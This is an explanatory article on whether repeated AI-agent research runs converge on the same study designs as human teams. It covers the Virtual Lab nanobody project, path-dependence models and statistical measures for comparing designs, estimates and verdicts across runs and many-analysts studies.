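# Would AI research teams reach the same designs as human teams? Convergence and path dependence in automated science

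## What would it mean for AI research runs to reach the same design?

Automated science is research in which AI agents do much of the work of planning a study, writing the code, analyzing the data and stating a conclusion. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, in a loop to carry out many steps. A run is one complete attempt at a research task by an agent or a team of agents, with no memory of other attempts. Runs cost little compared with human projects, so a laboratory can start the same project twenty times and compare the outcomes. Convergence means that separate runs have similar outcomes. Path dependence means that early events in a run change its outcome. Both affect how much anyone should conclude from a single automated study, and whether many copies of one model would explore a field as widely as many laboratories do.

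### One project, carried through once

Swanson, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the nonprofit research institute Biohub built one of the best-known systems of this kind. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, and in *Nature* in July 2025. Its task was to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, against recent variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

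Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* gives the fullest account of the procedure. A human scientist wrote a short description of a lead agent, the "Principal Investigator", giving its title, expertise, goal and role. The lead agent then picked three specialists in immunology, machine learning and computational biology. A "Scientific Critic" agent looked for errors. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones. For each meeting, the human set an agenda and a number of rounds, usually three. The specialists answered, the critic objected, and the lead agent asked follow-up questions. After five or ten minutes, the lead agent wrote a summary with a recommendation.

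After the first meeting, the lead agent recommended modifying existing nanobodies and named four. In later meetings, the agents chose the software and wrote the code. They produced 92 designs, 23 for each starting nanobody, which human scientists made and tested. Two showed promising binding to a recent variant while still binding the original virus. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ …*, humans wrote about 1 percent of the words in the conversations.

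The researchers could also run a meeting several times in parallel, with the same agenda and agents, and have the lead agent merge the summaries into one answer. Zou's diagram in *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists* shows five such meetings. Comparing the separate summaries would be a small test of convergence, but the merged answer hides how much they differed. Suppose that each meeting alone would favor nanobodies 70 percent of the time. If merging five summaries worked like a majority vote, the merged answer would favor nanobodies 84 percent of the time, so whole projects would look more alike than the individual meetings within them.

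Nobody has reported how similar the designs from separate runs would be. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, includes praise for the well-organized code and the question "how consistent is the pipeline when re-run?" It also notes that the preprint included no comparison with a simpler setup, such as ChatGPT alone, and gave no reason for the number of parallel meetings. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, an editorial on the *Nature* paper, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that teams of generic agents repeated the same arguments and often failed to settle on a strategy, while teams of specialists with a critic produced coherent ones. Neither they nor Biohub mention a second complete project from the same opening prompt or a human team given the same brief. The only comparison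 with people is about time. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) contrasts the system's few days with "several weeks or months" for a human researcher, but doesn't name anyone who did the work in that time.

The project's public record lacks a set of complete runs from the same start, each carried through to its own list of candidates. It also lacks a set of human groups with the same goal, software and budget for laboratory tests.

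The choice of nanobodies over antibodies shows why the repeat runs would be useful. In Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems*, Zou recalls that the agents judged nanobodies more promising from the start of their meetings. Freethink adds that the agents proposed trying both until the researchers revised the prompt to insist on one. Both accounts may be true, since the agents could have favored nanobodies but committed to them only when instructed to choose. In that case, the human prompt created the fork, a point where a study could defensibly go more than one way, and the original wording might have led to a project that pursued both.

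### Five things that can agree

Whether the Virtual Lab chose what human scientists would have chosen depends on which choice is compared. Stanford University calls the Virtual Lab's use of nanobodies instead of the more established antibodies unorthodox, while Kim and colleagues call the agents' preference for modifying existing nanobodies consistent with earlier human-led work. (The study they cite for this is an odd choice, since its title says it is about designing proteins from scratch.) The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns the type of molecule and the other concerns how to design it. Anyone who says two studies are "the same" therefore has to specify the level at which they match.

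| Level | What it covers | In the Virtual Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The general proposal | Change known nanobodies so that they bind new variants |
| Design | The choices that define the study: question, measures, sample, method and test | Four starting nanobodies, 23 variants of each, three computed scores, a laboratory binding test |
| Workflow | The steps of the work, and their order | Propose mutations, score their plausibility, predict the bound structure, estimate the binding energy, select, repeat |
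| Estimate | The numbers that come out | Predicted binding energies and measured binding |
| Verdict | The conclusion the run states | Two candidates deserve further work |

Agreement on an idea is the easiest kind of agreement to find and the least informative. Ferraz, Adan and colleagues (2025), in *Design of nanobody targeting SARS-CoV-2 spike glycoprotein using CDR-grafting …*, also set out to design nanobodies against the spike protein by computer. They used grafting, which transfers the binding loops onto a different nanobody frame, so the two projects shared nearly the same idea but differed in design. They also had different aims and resources, which makes the pair an illustration rather than a test. The Stanford Daily reports a similar match for a later and larger system from Zou's group. The system proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a drug to its target,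 against a lung cancer target called B7-H3, and Merck independently reached the same proposal some months later. The two proposals agree on a target and a type of drug, but the newspaper gives no details of either design to compare them further.

Runs can also reach similar scores by working on different things. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that tries to improve the training of a small language model through successive experiments. The score is bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better. Three runs from a cold start ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, after 75, 64 and 62 experiments. The agents kept about one proposed change in ten, but the changes they worked on differed between runs. In one run they adjusted the optimizer's internal iterations and the model's attention windows, in another the learning rates, and in the third the batch size and the encoding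 of word positions. *AutoScientists* concludes that different orders of proposals lead to the same productive region. That is a fair reading of the three scores, but similar scores are poor evidence that the final training recipes were the same, since many recipes can perform equally well.

Averages can hide disagreement too. For *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in physics, researchers ran one agent three times on all 26 tasks. The mean score was 0.316, with a standard deviation of only 0.011 between runs, and tasks that were hard in one run tended to be hard in the others. But scores on several of the open-ended design tasks varied considerably between attempts. Such changes can cancel out, which would explain the stable mean. The agent failed some other tasks all three times, which is also a form of agreement.

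Runs can also agree at one of the last two levels, the estimate and the verdict, but not at the other. Two runs may estimate the same small effect with the same margin of error, and one may report support for the hypothesis while the other reports an effect too small to matter. Runs with quite different estimates can also all conclude that the hypothesis is supported.

### Re-running code, repeating a run, replicating a finding

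The PREreview reviewers praised the Virtual Lab because anyone can re-run its notebooks, but they also asked what would happen if the Virtual Lab itself were re-run. They used "re-run" for two different operations, and scientists commonly use it, or "reproduce", for a third.

Re-running saved scripts on the same data checks the computation. The scripts already fix every choice the agents made, so a perfect match is no evidence that the agents would make those choices again. Even a match can depend on the seed, the random number from which a program starts. *EasyNano* (2026) presents a conventional program for designing nanobodies, with no agents in it. The program gave substantially different results across three seeds for each target. For one target, the ranking of candidates from a single seed had a correlation of only 0.486 (p = 0.33) with the median ranking over several seeds. These figures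 imply about six ranked items, so the correlation is a rough estimate. A team that used a single seed could have taken the wrong candidates to the laboratory.

Testing for convergence means repeating the whole run from the opening prompt and letting the agents make every choice again. For the Virtual Lab, that would mean new meetings and perhaps different specialists, software and starting nanobodies.

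Replicating a finding means testing the same claim on new data. Another laboratory might produce the two promising nanobodies again and measure their binding with fresh material. This would test a claim about the virus and the protein, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who or what had the idea.

Success in one of these operations is weak evidence of success in the others. Twenty runs may all choose the same flawed analysis of the same data set and get results that match to the third decimal but don't hold on new data. A finding may also replicate even though only one run in twenty would have looked for it.

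### What one AI run should be compared with

Every run of a model begins with the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. Twenty runs are therefore closer to one researcher answering the same question twenty times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than to twenty human teams.

Suppose the result of an attempt is μ + a + e, where μ is the average over all competent researchers, a is the lasting inclination of one researcher or one model, and e is whatever changes from attempt to attempt. Twenty teams supply twenty values of both a and e, while twenty runs of one model supply twenty values of e but only one of a. If a has a standard deviation of 3 and e of 1, and the model is a typical member of the population, the average of the twenty teams will miss μ by about 0.7 and the average of the twenty runs by about 3. A thousand runs would still miss by about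 3, because they all share the same a. The runs would also be about three times closer together than the teams, which readers could mistake for greater reliability.

In one case of a shared inclination, reported by Freethink, the agents recommended the structure-prediction program AlphaFold-Multimer over the newer AlphaFold 3 because AlphaFold 3 came out after GPT-4o's training data ended. Every new run without access to current literature would have had the same gap, whereas among twenty human laboratories at the time, some would probably have heard of the new program. Giving the agents different roles doesn't remove this problem, because the immunologist and the computational biologist were the same model with different instructions. Swanson told The Stanford Daily that the agents "were too agreeable with each other".

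The analogy with a forgetful researcher is imperfect, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a changed opening instruction can affect them more than a change of mood would affect a person. But it suggests which comparisons are fair. The spread between runs of one model should be compared with the spread between repeated attempts by one analyst. The spread between different models should be compared with the spread between human teams, which many-analysts studies measure by having teams separately test one hypothesis on the same data. Human teams are hardly independent, since they read the same journals, attend the same conferences and learn from one another's students. The second comparison still somewhat overstates how independent the models are, because their developers train them on overlapping text.

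### Path dependence

Suppose twenty runs end with different designs. The differences may be the sum of dozens of small choices that each run made by chance. Or each run may have made one early choice by chance and built everything else on it. The Pólya urn, a model with colored balls, helps distinguish these two explanations.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same color. Then do it again, and keep going. If the first two draws are red, the urn holds three red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 3/4. The expected final share of red is also 3/4. To see why, take an urn with r red balls out of n. The next draw is red with probability r/n, which leaves r + 1 red balls out of n + 1. Otherwise r red balls remain out of n + 1. The expected new share is

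[ (r/n)(r + 1) + ((n − r)/n) r ] / (n + 1) = r/n,

exactly the share before the draw. On average, later draws do nothing to undo the first two. Each urn does settle, because one more ball hardly matters among thousands, but different urns settle on different shares. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the examples of 80 to 20 in one urn and 63 to 37 in another. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share is equally likely. After two reds, the chance that red still ends up in the minority is only one in eight.

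If we instead toss a fair coin and the first two tosses are heads, the expected share of heads is 0.51 after 100 tosses and 0.501 after 1,000. The share tends to 1/2 whatever the first tosses were.

Economists worked out the definitions while trying to explain how markets settle on one technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) opens with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and no rule of the road exists. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody drives on it. Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events lead, in all likelihood, to the same outcome, so the choice of side is not ergodic.

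*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses its main model to show how a market can lock in to one technology. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose the buyers who prefer B initially value it 3 points above A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Once A leads by more than 30 adopters, these buyers choose A too, and so does everyone from then on. Arthur stresses that the winner need not be the better technology. In a research run, scripts, notes and cleaned data could play the role of earlier adopters, since each file written for one method makes it harder to switch to another.

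David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path-dependent processes as random processes whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what has happened along the way. David also defines them negatively, as processes "unable to shake free of their history".

Page distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects where the process settles. If the urn's rule is changed so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite color, then after two reds the urn holds one red ball and three blue, and the chance of red has dropped to 1/4. Earlier draws affect the next one, but the share of red always returns to 1/2 in the long run. Likewise, an agent's first result may decide its second experiment without changing the design it ends up with.

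Page uses "path-dependent" more strictly than David does, reserving it for processes in which the order of events matters. The Pólya urn depends only on how many balls of each color have been drawn, so Page jokingly calls it "phat-dependent". *Path Dependence – A Foundational Concept for Historical Social Science*, a survey by David, counts the urn as path-dependent. David's broader sense is the useful one for research runs. In this sense, a run is path-dependent if early events change where it ends and the effect doesn't fade as the run continues.

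It is hard to show that an effect of history "doesn't fade" when the runs stop. Page cites a theorem that history stops mattering in the long run if a process has finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from any state to any other. An agent that can always scrap its plan might meet those conditions given unlimited time, but its time is always limited. In *AutoScientists*, the gap of 0.0018 between the best and the worst run came from a single experiment, which the best run tried as its 54th and the worst had not reached when the researchers halted it. With more time the gap might have closed, and the order of experiments would have affected only the speed. If the gap had persisted, that would have suggested a lasting effect. The final scores alone can't show which would have happened.

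Variation between runs does not prove path dependence either. If you toss a fair coin ten times and repeat this twenty times, the share of heads will typically range from about 0.2 to 0.8, though no toss affects another. Even complete records of every step may not show whether runs are path dependent. Suppose you have a large set of biased coins, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally common, and you pick one for each series and toss it many times. The resulting sequences have exactly the same probabilities as sequences from Pólya urns. For example, two heads in a row and two reds in a row each have a chance of 1/3. So runs that started with some unnoticed difference, such as a reworded prompt or an updated model, can leave the same records as runs that started alike and locked in early. For a related reason, David and Page both insist on distinguishing path dependence from chaos, in which fixed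 rules make tiny differences in the starting point grow large. The Virtual Lab's researchers changed the starting point when they rewrote the prompt, and the agents then committed to nanobodies. That episode is evidence of sensitivity to instructions, but little evidence of what an early chance event would do.

Agreement, in turn, doesn't rule out path dependence. If an urn starts with 99 red balls and one blue and follows Pólya's rule, it will almost certainly end up more than 90 percent red; the exceptions are about three in 100,000. An observer who watched twenty such urns would almost certainly see them all converge on red, and might conclude that the early draws don't matter. But if someone adds 100 blue balls at the start, the expected final share of red drops to just under one half. Training may create a similar initial bias in a language model. All its runs share the same training,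 so they may all open with the same choice, and that choice may still govern everything that follows. To find out, an experimenter has to replace the first choice with another and let the agents continue from there.

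## How can the similarity of research runs be measured?

An experiment on convergence needs a numerical measure of how similar two runs are, with a separate measure for each level of agreement. An invented example shows how these measures work. Eight runs of one agent receive the same records from 60 schools and are asked whether pupils get better grades when lessons start later.

### Designs as lists of choices

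Run A used linear regression, controlled for family income, dropped the smallest schools and computed clustered standard errors, which allow for pupils in one school resembling one another. Run B made the same choices, except that it got its standard errors by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of the schools. Jaccard similarity is the number of choices that appear in both designs divided by the number that appear in either:

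J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B share three of their five distinct choices, so J = 0.6. J ranges from 0 for designs with nothing in common to 1 for identical designs.

The formula leaves out choices that neither run made, which matters when the list is long. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared human teams with 20 runs each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, using a list of 174 yes/no decisions. If A and B had made only their five choices out of 174, counting shared absences would make them agree on 172 entries, or 99 percent, and almost any two studies would score about as high. Requiring a perfect match would instead count even very similar runs as different. Two runs with a 95 percent chance of agreeing on each of 174 independent decisions would match on all of them about once in 7,500 pairs.

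Jaccard similarity also depends on how finely the list divides the choices. A and B agree at three of four forks, or 75 percent, but their one disagreement puts two entries in the denominator, so they score 3/5, or 0.60. The list that Alizadeh and colleagues used has a separate entry for each country in the data. Suppose two specifications, each a complete path through the forks of a data analysis, cover the same 13 countries but differ in all four of their other choices. They score 13/21, or 0.62, which is higher than the score for A and B.

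Common defaults inflate the score too. If the list also recorded that A and B both used the grade file and reported a 95 percent interval, as any competent run would, their similarity would rise from 3/5 to 5/7, or 0.71. In the immigration data that Alizadeh and colleagues studied, every group used the 2006 survey wave, so including that choice raises the similarity of every pair without helping to tell the pairs apart.

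Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether two species live on the same islands more often than chance would explain. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the score to expect from independent lists. If one run takes each option with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected similarity is

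pq / (p + q − pq)

The expected value is 0.33 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.82 when both are 0.9. Chung and colleagues subtract it to get a "centered" coefficient.

Their formula gives a run the same probability of choosing every option, but some research options are far more popular than others. If every run takes three standard options and has a 10 percent chance of taking each of ten others, independent runs will have an average similarity of about 0.67, but the formula, given the average probability, predicts 0.18. A safer baseline comes from shuffling each option among the runs at random, without changing how many runs chose it, and recomputing the similarity many times.

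Whether to subtract a baseline depends on the question. Researchers who want to know whether one run copied another should exclude shared defaults, because runs can adopt these independently. But if they want to know whether runs end with the same design, a default that every run adopts counts as similarity, and they should exclude only the choices forced by the task.

### Spread over methods

For a single fork, it is often more useful to describe the whole set of runs than to compare pairs. If a share pᵢ of the runs uses method i, the Shannon entropy is

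H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits, and 2 to the power H is the effective number of methods, meaning the number of equally popular methods that would give the same entropy. If four of the eight school runs use regression and four compare matched pairs of schools, H is 1 bit and the effective number is 2. If seven use regression and one uses matching, H is 0.17 + 0.375, or about 0.54 bits, and the effective number is about 1.5.

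Ecologists call such effective numbers Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. For the 7–1 split, a plain count gives 2, the entropy version 1.5, and the version based on the chance that two random draws match (1/Σpᵢ²) gives 1.3. All of them depend on the number of runs, because small samples tend to miss rare methods. To compare 150 agent runs with 20 human teams, an analyst should draw random sets of 20 from the agent runs.

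Entropy needs fixed categories and treats all of them as equally different, so linear regression is as far from logistic regression as it is from interviewing teachers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from similarities instead. Put the similarity of every pair of runs in a square table K, with 1 for each run's similarity to itself, and divide the table by n, the number of runs. Then compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the contents of the table divide among independent patterns. They add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares in the entropy formula:

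Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For n runs, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to n if no two have anything in common. If runs A and B have a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 1.65, which means the two runs are as diverse as 1.65 completely different ones.

The more common summary, average similarity over all pairs, can miss how choices are related. Suppose the eight runs split evenly between regression and matching, and also between course grades and exam scores. Two runs have a similarity of 1 if they share both choices, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. If every regression run uses course grades and every matching run uses exam scores, the eight runs contain two designs. If the two choices are unrelated, the runs contain four designs, with two runs each. The average similarity is 0.43 in both cases, but the Vendi score is 2 in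 the first and 2.83 in the second.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, which lets an analyst choose how much weight to give rare designs. The result still depends on how well the similarities between designs are measured. The formula also requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Jaccard similarities always meet that condition, but a language model's ratings of how alike two studies are may not.

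For free text, researchers often compute similarity from embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 embedding-based measures of diversity, which can give quite different results on the same data. They separated diversity into three components: the number of categories, how evenly items fill them, and how far apart the categories lie. They then built series of data sets in which only one component grew and checked whether each measure grew with it. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three components, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall. But each data set had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for a set of twenty research runs.

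### Workflows

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents doing the same 16 computer tasks. A language model divided each recording into steps and matched the steps of one worker with those of another, and people then corrected the matches. One measure of similarity is the share of steps across both recordings that have a match. The other is the share of matched steps that occur in the same order in both recordings.

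Suppose run A loaded the data, dropped the small schools, plotted the grades, fitted the regression and wrote a report. Run B plotted the grades before dropping the schools and added a bootstrap step before the report. Ten of their eleven steps have a match, or 91 percent. The lines for plotting and dropping cross, so three of the five matched steps kept their order, or 60 percent. (Moving a single step would restore the order, so another analyst might reasonably say four out of five.)

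Both measures tend to be high for trivial reasons. Nobody can fit a regression before loading the data, so much of the order is fixed in advance. And almost any two analyses match if the steps are as broad as "prepare data" and "analyze". Wang and colleagues found that the broad steps of agents and people mostly matched, but one level deeper, agents matched 34.9 percent of the steps of people who wrote programs and 7.1 percent of the steps of people who didn't. They treat 50 percent as the chance level for the broad steps. Comparing workflows from unrelated tasks would give a better baseline, since even those share steps such as opening files and saving results.

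### Estimates and verdicts

Suppose the four regression runs estimate that later lessons raise grades by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the four matching runs estimate 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, is 1.0 (from 0.2 to 1.2). Within either method it is no more than 0.1, so nearly all the spread comes from one fork, the choice of method. Gao and Xiao (2026) found a similar pattern in one test in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, where 150 agents analyzed the same stock-market data. The agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume had an interquartile range of 10.69 percentage points a year, but the range was at most 0.25 among agents that measured volume the same way.

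An interquartile range can hide a minority of runs that differ from the rest. If seven school runs had used regression and one had used matching, the middle half would contain only regression estimates, and the range would be at most 0.2. The range also doesn't measure where the estimates lie, so it could be small even if the agents agreed on a number that no human team found.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D, compares two sets of estimates. At each value x, the two sets have some share of their estimates at or below x, and D is the largest gap between those shares. Suppose eight human teams produce spread-out estimates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, while eight agent estimates form two clumps, with half of them at or below 0.3. Only a quarter of the human estimates are that low, and no other value gives a larger gap, so D = 0.25. With eight estimates in each set, D would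 have to reach 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so finding no significant difference between such small groups is weak evidence that they agree.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also poor at detecting differences at the extremes, because both shares start at 0 and end at 1. The Anderson–Darling test adds up the squared gaps over the whole range and divides each by H(1 − H), where H is the share of all estimates, from both groups, at or below that point. Dividing this way gives more weight to the two ends, so the test is the better choice if the worry is that a few agents produce extreme estimates.

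The simplest measure of similarity between verdicts is the share of pairs of runs that agree. If seven of eight runs report support, 21 of the 28 pairs agree, or 75 percent. If the runs split 4–4, 12 of the 28 pairs agree, or 43 percent.

### Maps for work without a list of choices

A long computer program or an open-ended proposal may not fit any list of choices. People and language models also find it hard to rate the similarity of two programs as a number, such as 0.7, but they can say which of two programs is closer to a third. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to map the programs that agents wrote over hours or days of trying to raise a score.

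They removed exact duplicates and took up to 51 evenly spaced programs from each run. A language model rewrote each program as a plain specification of what it does, so that variable names and layout wouldn't make programs from one run look alike. The same model then ranked the three pairs in a group of three programs from most to least similar. In the school example, it might rank A and B as the closest pair, then A and a matching run C, then B and C. This ranking implies that A is closer to B than to C, B is closer to A than to C, and C is closer to A than to B. The t-STE method then places all the programs on a flat map so that the distances agree with as many of these comparisons as possible.

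Cai and colleagues held out a fifth of the judgments when fitting the maps. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85 percent of the held-out judgments, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 56 percent for a rule that treats programs from the same run as more similar. A second fitting method reached 83 percent. So the maps capture how the model judged similarity, but this test doesn't measure whether human experts would judge it the same way. The same model also wrote the descriptions and compared them, so any blind spot affects both steps.

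Distances on such maps can depend heavily on the fitting method. One agent's move between two successive programs was 43 times the typical step with the first method and 10 times with the second, though both used the same judgments. The clusters also need care, because k-means, the method that drew them, divides any set of points into groups, even if they have no natural clusters. On a scheduling task, the groups overlapped so heavily that Cai and colleagues drew no conclusions from them.

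### Comparing AI runs with human teams

A similarity of 0.45 between an AI design and a human one means little without knowing how similar human designs are to one another. The natural standard is that AI designs resemble human ones if AI–human pairs are as similar as human–human pairs. If agents chose exactly as human teams do, AI–AI pairs would be equally similar too. A single fork with two options shows why this last condition is essential. The table gives the chance that two members of the named groups choose the same option.

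| Share choosing regression | Human–human | AI–human | AI–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans 50%, AI 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Humans 50%, AI 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Humans 70%, AI 100% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In the second row, AI–human pairs are exactly as similar as human–human pairs, though the agents never use a method that half the human teams prefer. In the third, the agents look more human than the humans do, because they always take the most popular option. One way to combine the three numbers is

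human–human + AI–AI − 2 × AI–human

For one fork, this equals the sum of the squared differences between the groups' shares, so it is zero only when each option has the same share in both groups. The three rows give 0, 0.5 and 0.18. The problem occurs in practice. Alizadeh and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.45 for both Codex–human and human–human pairs, but 0.70 for pairs of Codex specifications.

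Those figures compare specifications, and one run can contain dozens. Alizadeh and colleagues excluded only the comparison of a specification with itself, so the within-group figures include pairs from the same run, which often repeat one preferred analysis with a small change. AI–human pairs always come from different runs. Suppose each of eight agent runs produces ten specifications with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.4 to those of other runs. Of the 3,160 pairs, 360 come from the same run, and the average similarity is 0.46. Eight human teams with one specification each and the same similarity of 0.4 between teams would look more diverse than the agents, but only because the agents' average includes pairs from the same run.

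This effect is probably modest in the actual data, because the average and spread of specifications per run imply that about 6 percent of Claude Code pairs and 8 percent of Codex pairs came from the same run. The unequal weight of runs may matter more. Claude Code's runs contained between 14 and 107 specifications, so the largest counted almost eight times as much as the smallest. The hundreds of thousands of pairs also come from only 20 runs, so a test that treats each pair as an independent observation will greatly understate the uncertainty.

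The remedy is to average the similarities between the specifications of two runs, so that each pair of runs supplies one number, and to leave out pairs of specifications from the same run. The margin of error can be estimated by resampling whole runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues report how many estimates were significant, they weight each specification by 1/n, where n is the number of specifications in its run. Pairs of specifications could be weighted in the same way.

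Agents can mistake agreement among analyses of the same data for independent evidence. In *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark of brain-imaging analysis, a Claude model judged a claim to be supported, partly because 94 percent of its analysis variants gave significant results. All the variants used the same participants, and the model's bootstrap interval included zero.

### What a given number of runs can show

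If each run chooses a given design with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10 percent, eight runs all miss the design 43 percent of the time, and 20 runs all miss it 12 percent of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent.

The same formula also limits how probable a design can be if it has not appeared in n runs. The 95 percent upper limit on its probability, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which concerns side effects in small medical trials, gives the solution as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. If a design appears in none of 150 runs, the upper limit is therefore about 2 percent.

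Gao and Xiao report such a case, in which none of their 150 agents estimated trends from relative changes, an approach that 58 percent of human teams had used in an earlier study. Five human teams picked at random would all have missed this approach only about once in 77 tries, so chance can't explain why no agent used it. But the 2 percent limit holds only for the conditions of the experiment. The agents used two Claude models, and for the one with 50 runs the limit is about 6 percent. Gao and Xiao also note that they asked the agents for an average change per year, which favors the method that all the agents chose. More runs with the same instructions would lower the limit but wouldn't show what the agents would do with different instructions.

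Splits are uncertain as well. If an agent chose between two methods by tossing a fair coin, eight runs would split 7–1 or 8–0 about 7 percent of the time, so a 7–1 split in the school example is only moderate evidence that the agent prefers regression.

### Who codes the designs

Every measure of design similarity depends on somebody turning code and reports into a list of choices, and small errors in that step can change the result a lot. Suppose two identical runs each made 15 of the 174 choices on a list, and a coder gets each entry wrong 5 percent of the time. The expected similarity falls from 1 to about 0.46, mostly because the coder wrongly marks some of the many choices that neither run made. Errors can also make runs look more alike, for example if a coder fills in the standard method whenever a report doesn't name one.

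Alizadeh and colleagues used fixed text patterns to code the agents' files but took the human teams' codes from the original study, so some of the distance between agents and humans may come from the difference in coding. They took the agents' countries only from the code that ran, because the written plans also named countries that the agents had excluded. The list of choices to code came from the human study, so it has no entry for choices that only agents make. They searched the written plans separately and found several methods that only the agents' plans named, such as repeating the analysis with one country left out each time.

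Language models can label far more code and prose than human annotators can, but the results may depend on the model. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares different language models' measurements of the same company earnings calls and reports that they diverge. An apparent difference between two research runs could likewise come from inconsistent labeling. Labeling the same run several times, with more than one model, shows how much the labels vary when the run does not change.

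The basic check is to have people code a random sample from both groups without knowing which designs came from agents. Raw agreement flatters the model when most answers are "no". Suppose a model and a person each find bootstrapping in 10 of 100 runs, but only four of those are the same runs. They agree on 88 runs out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

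Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.33. Calculating kappa separately for each choice would show which entries to drop or redefine. Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.64 and 0.78 between a language model and people on whether the steps were coherent and distinct, which is easier to judge than whether two steps match.

Human coders disagree too, mostly on entries that require interpretation. For *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded published AI research systems and had a second coder repeat the work. The coders agreed less about how autonomous a system was, or how it selected its results, than about which files its developers had released. Only 38 percent of the 24 working systems came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. For the rest, an outsider would have to code the design from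 what the final paper reports.

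## How much do human teams differ when given the same question?

Many-analysts studies are the best evidence of how much human researchers differ. The organizers give every team the same question and data, so these studies cover only part of a research design. A few projects have let each team design its own experiment.

### Different results from the same data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Their median estimate was that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest (an odds ratio of 1.31). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction and nine found no significant effect, so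 two teams picked at random would agree on whether the effect was significant 56 percent of the time.

The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, but the middle half lay between 1.21 and 1.39. Only two were above 1.71, and both were very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Two teams both arrived at 1.28, but only one of the results was significant, because its interval ran from 1.04 to 1.57 while the other ran from 0.77 to 2.13. The teams had commented on one another's methods before they submitted these final estimates, so fully separate teams might have differed more.

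In brain imaging, the amount of disagreement depended heavily on the hypothesis. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region, and answered yes or no. No two teams used the same workflow. For one hypothesis 84.3 percent of teams said yes, for three others only 5.7 percent did, and for the remaining five between 21.4 and 37.1 percent did. Two teams picked at random would agree 89 percent of the time on the least disputed hypotheses but only 53 percent of the time on the most disputed one.

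The teams agreed more before they turned their results into a yes or a no. Each team also submitted a map of the statistical evidence across the whole brain, with no cutoff for significance. Within the main cluster of teams, these maps had an average correlation between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the hypothesis, yet teams in the cluster still gave different answers. Differences in how teams turned maps into answers weren't the only cause, because the answers varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cutoff and one definition of each region to all the maps.

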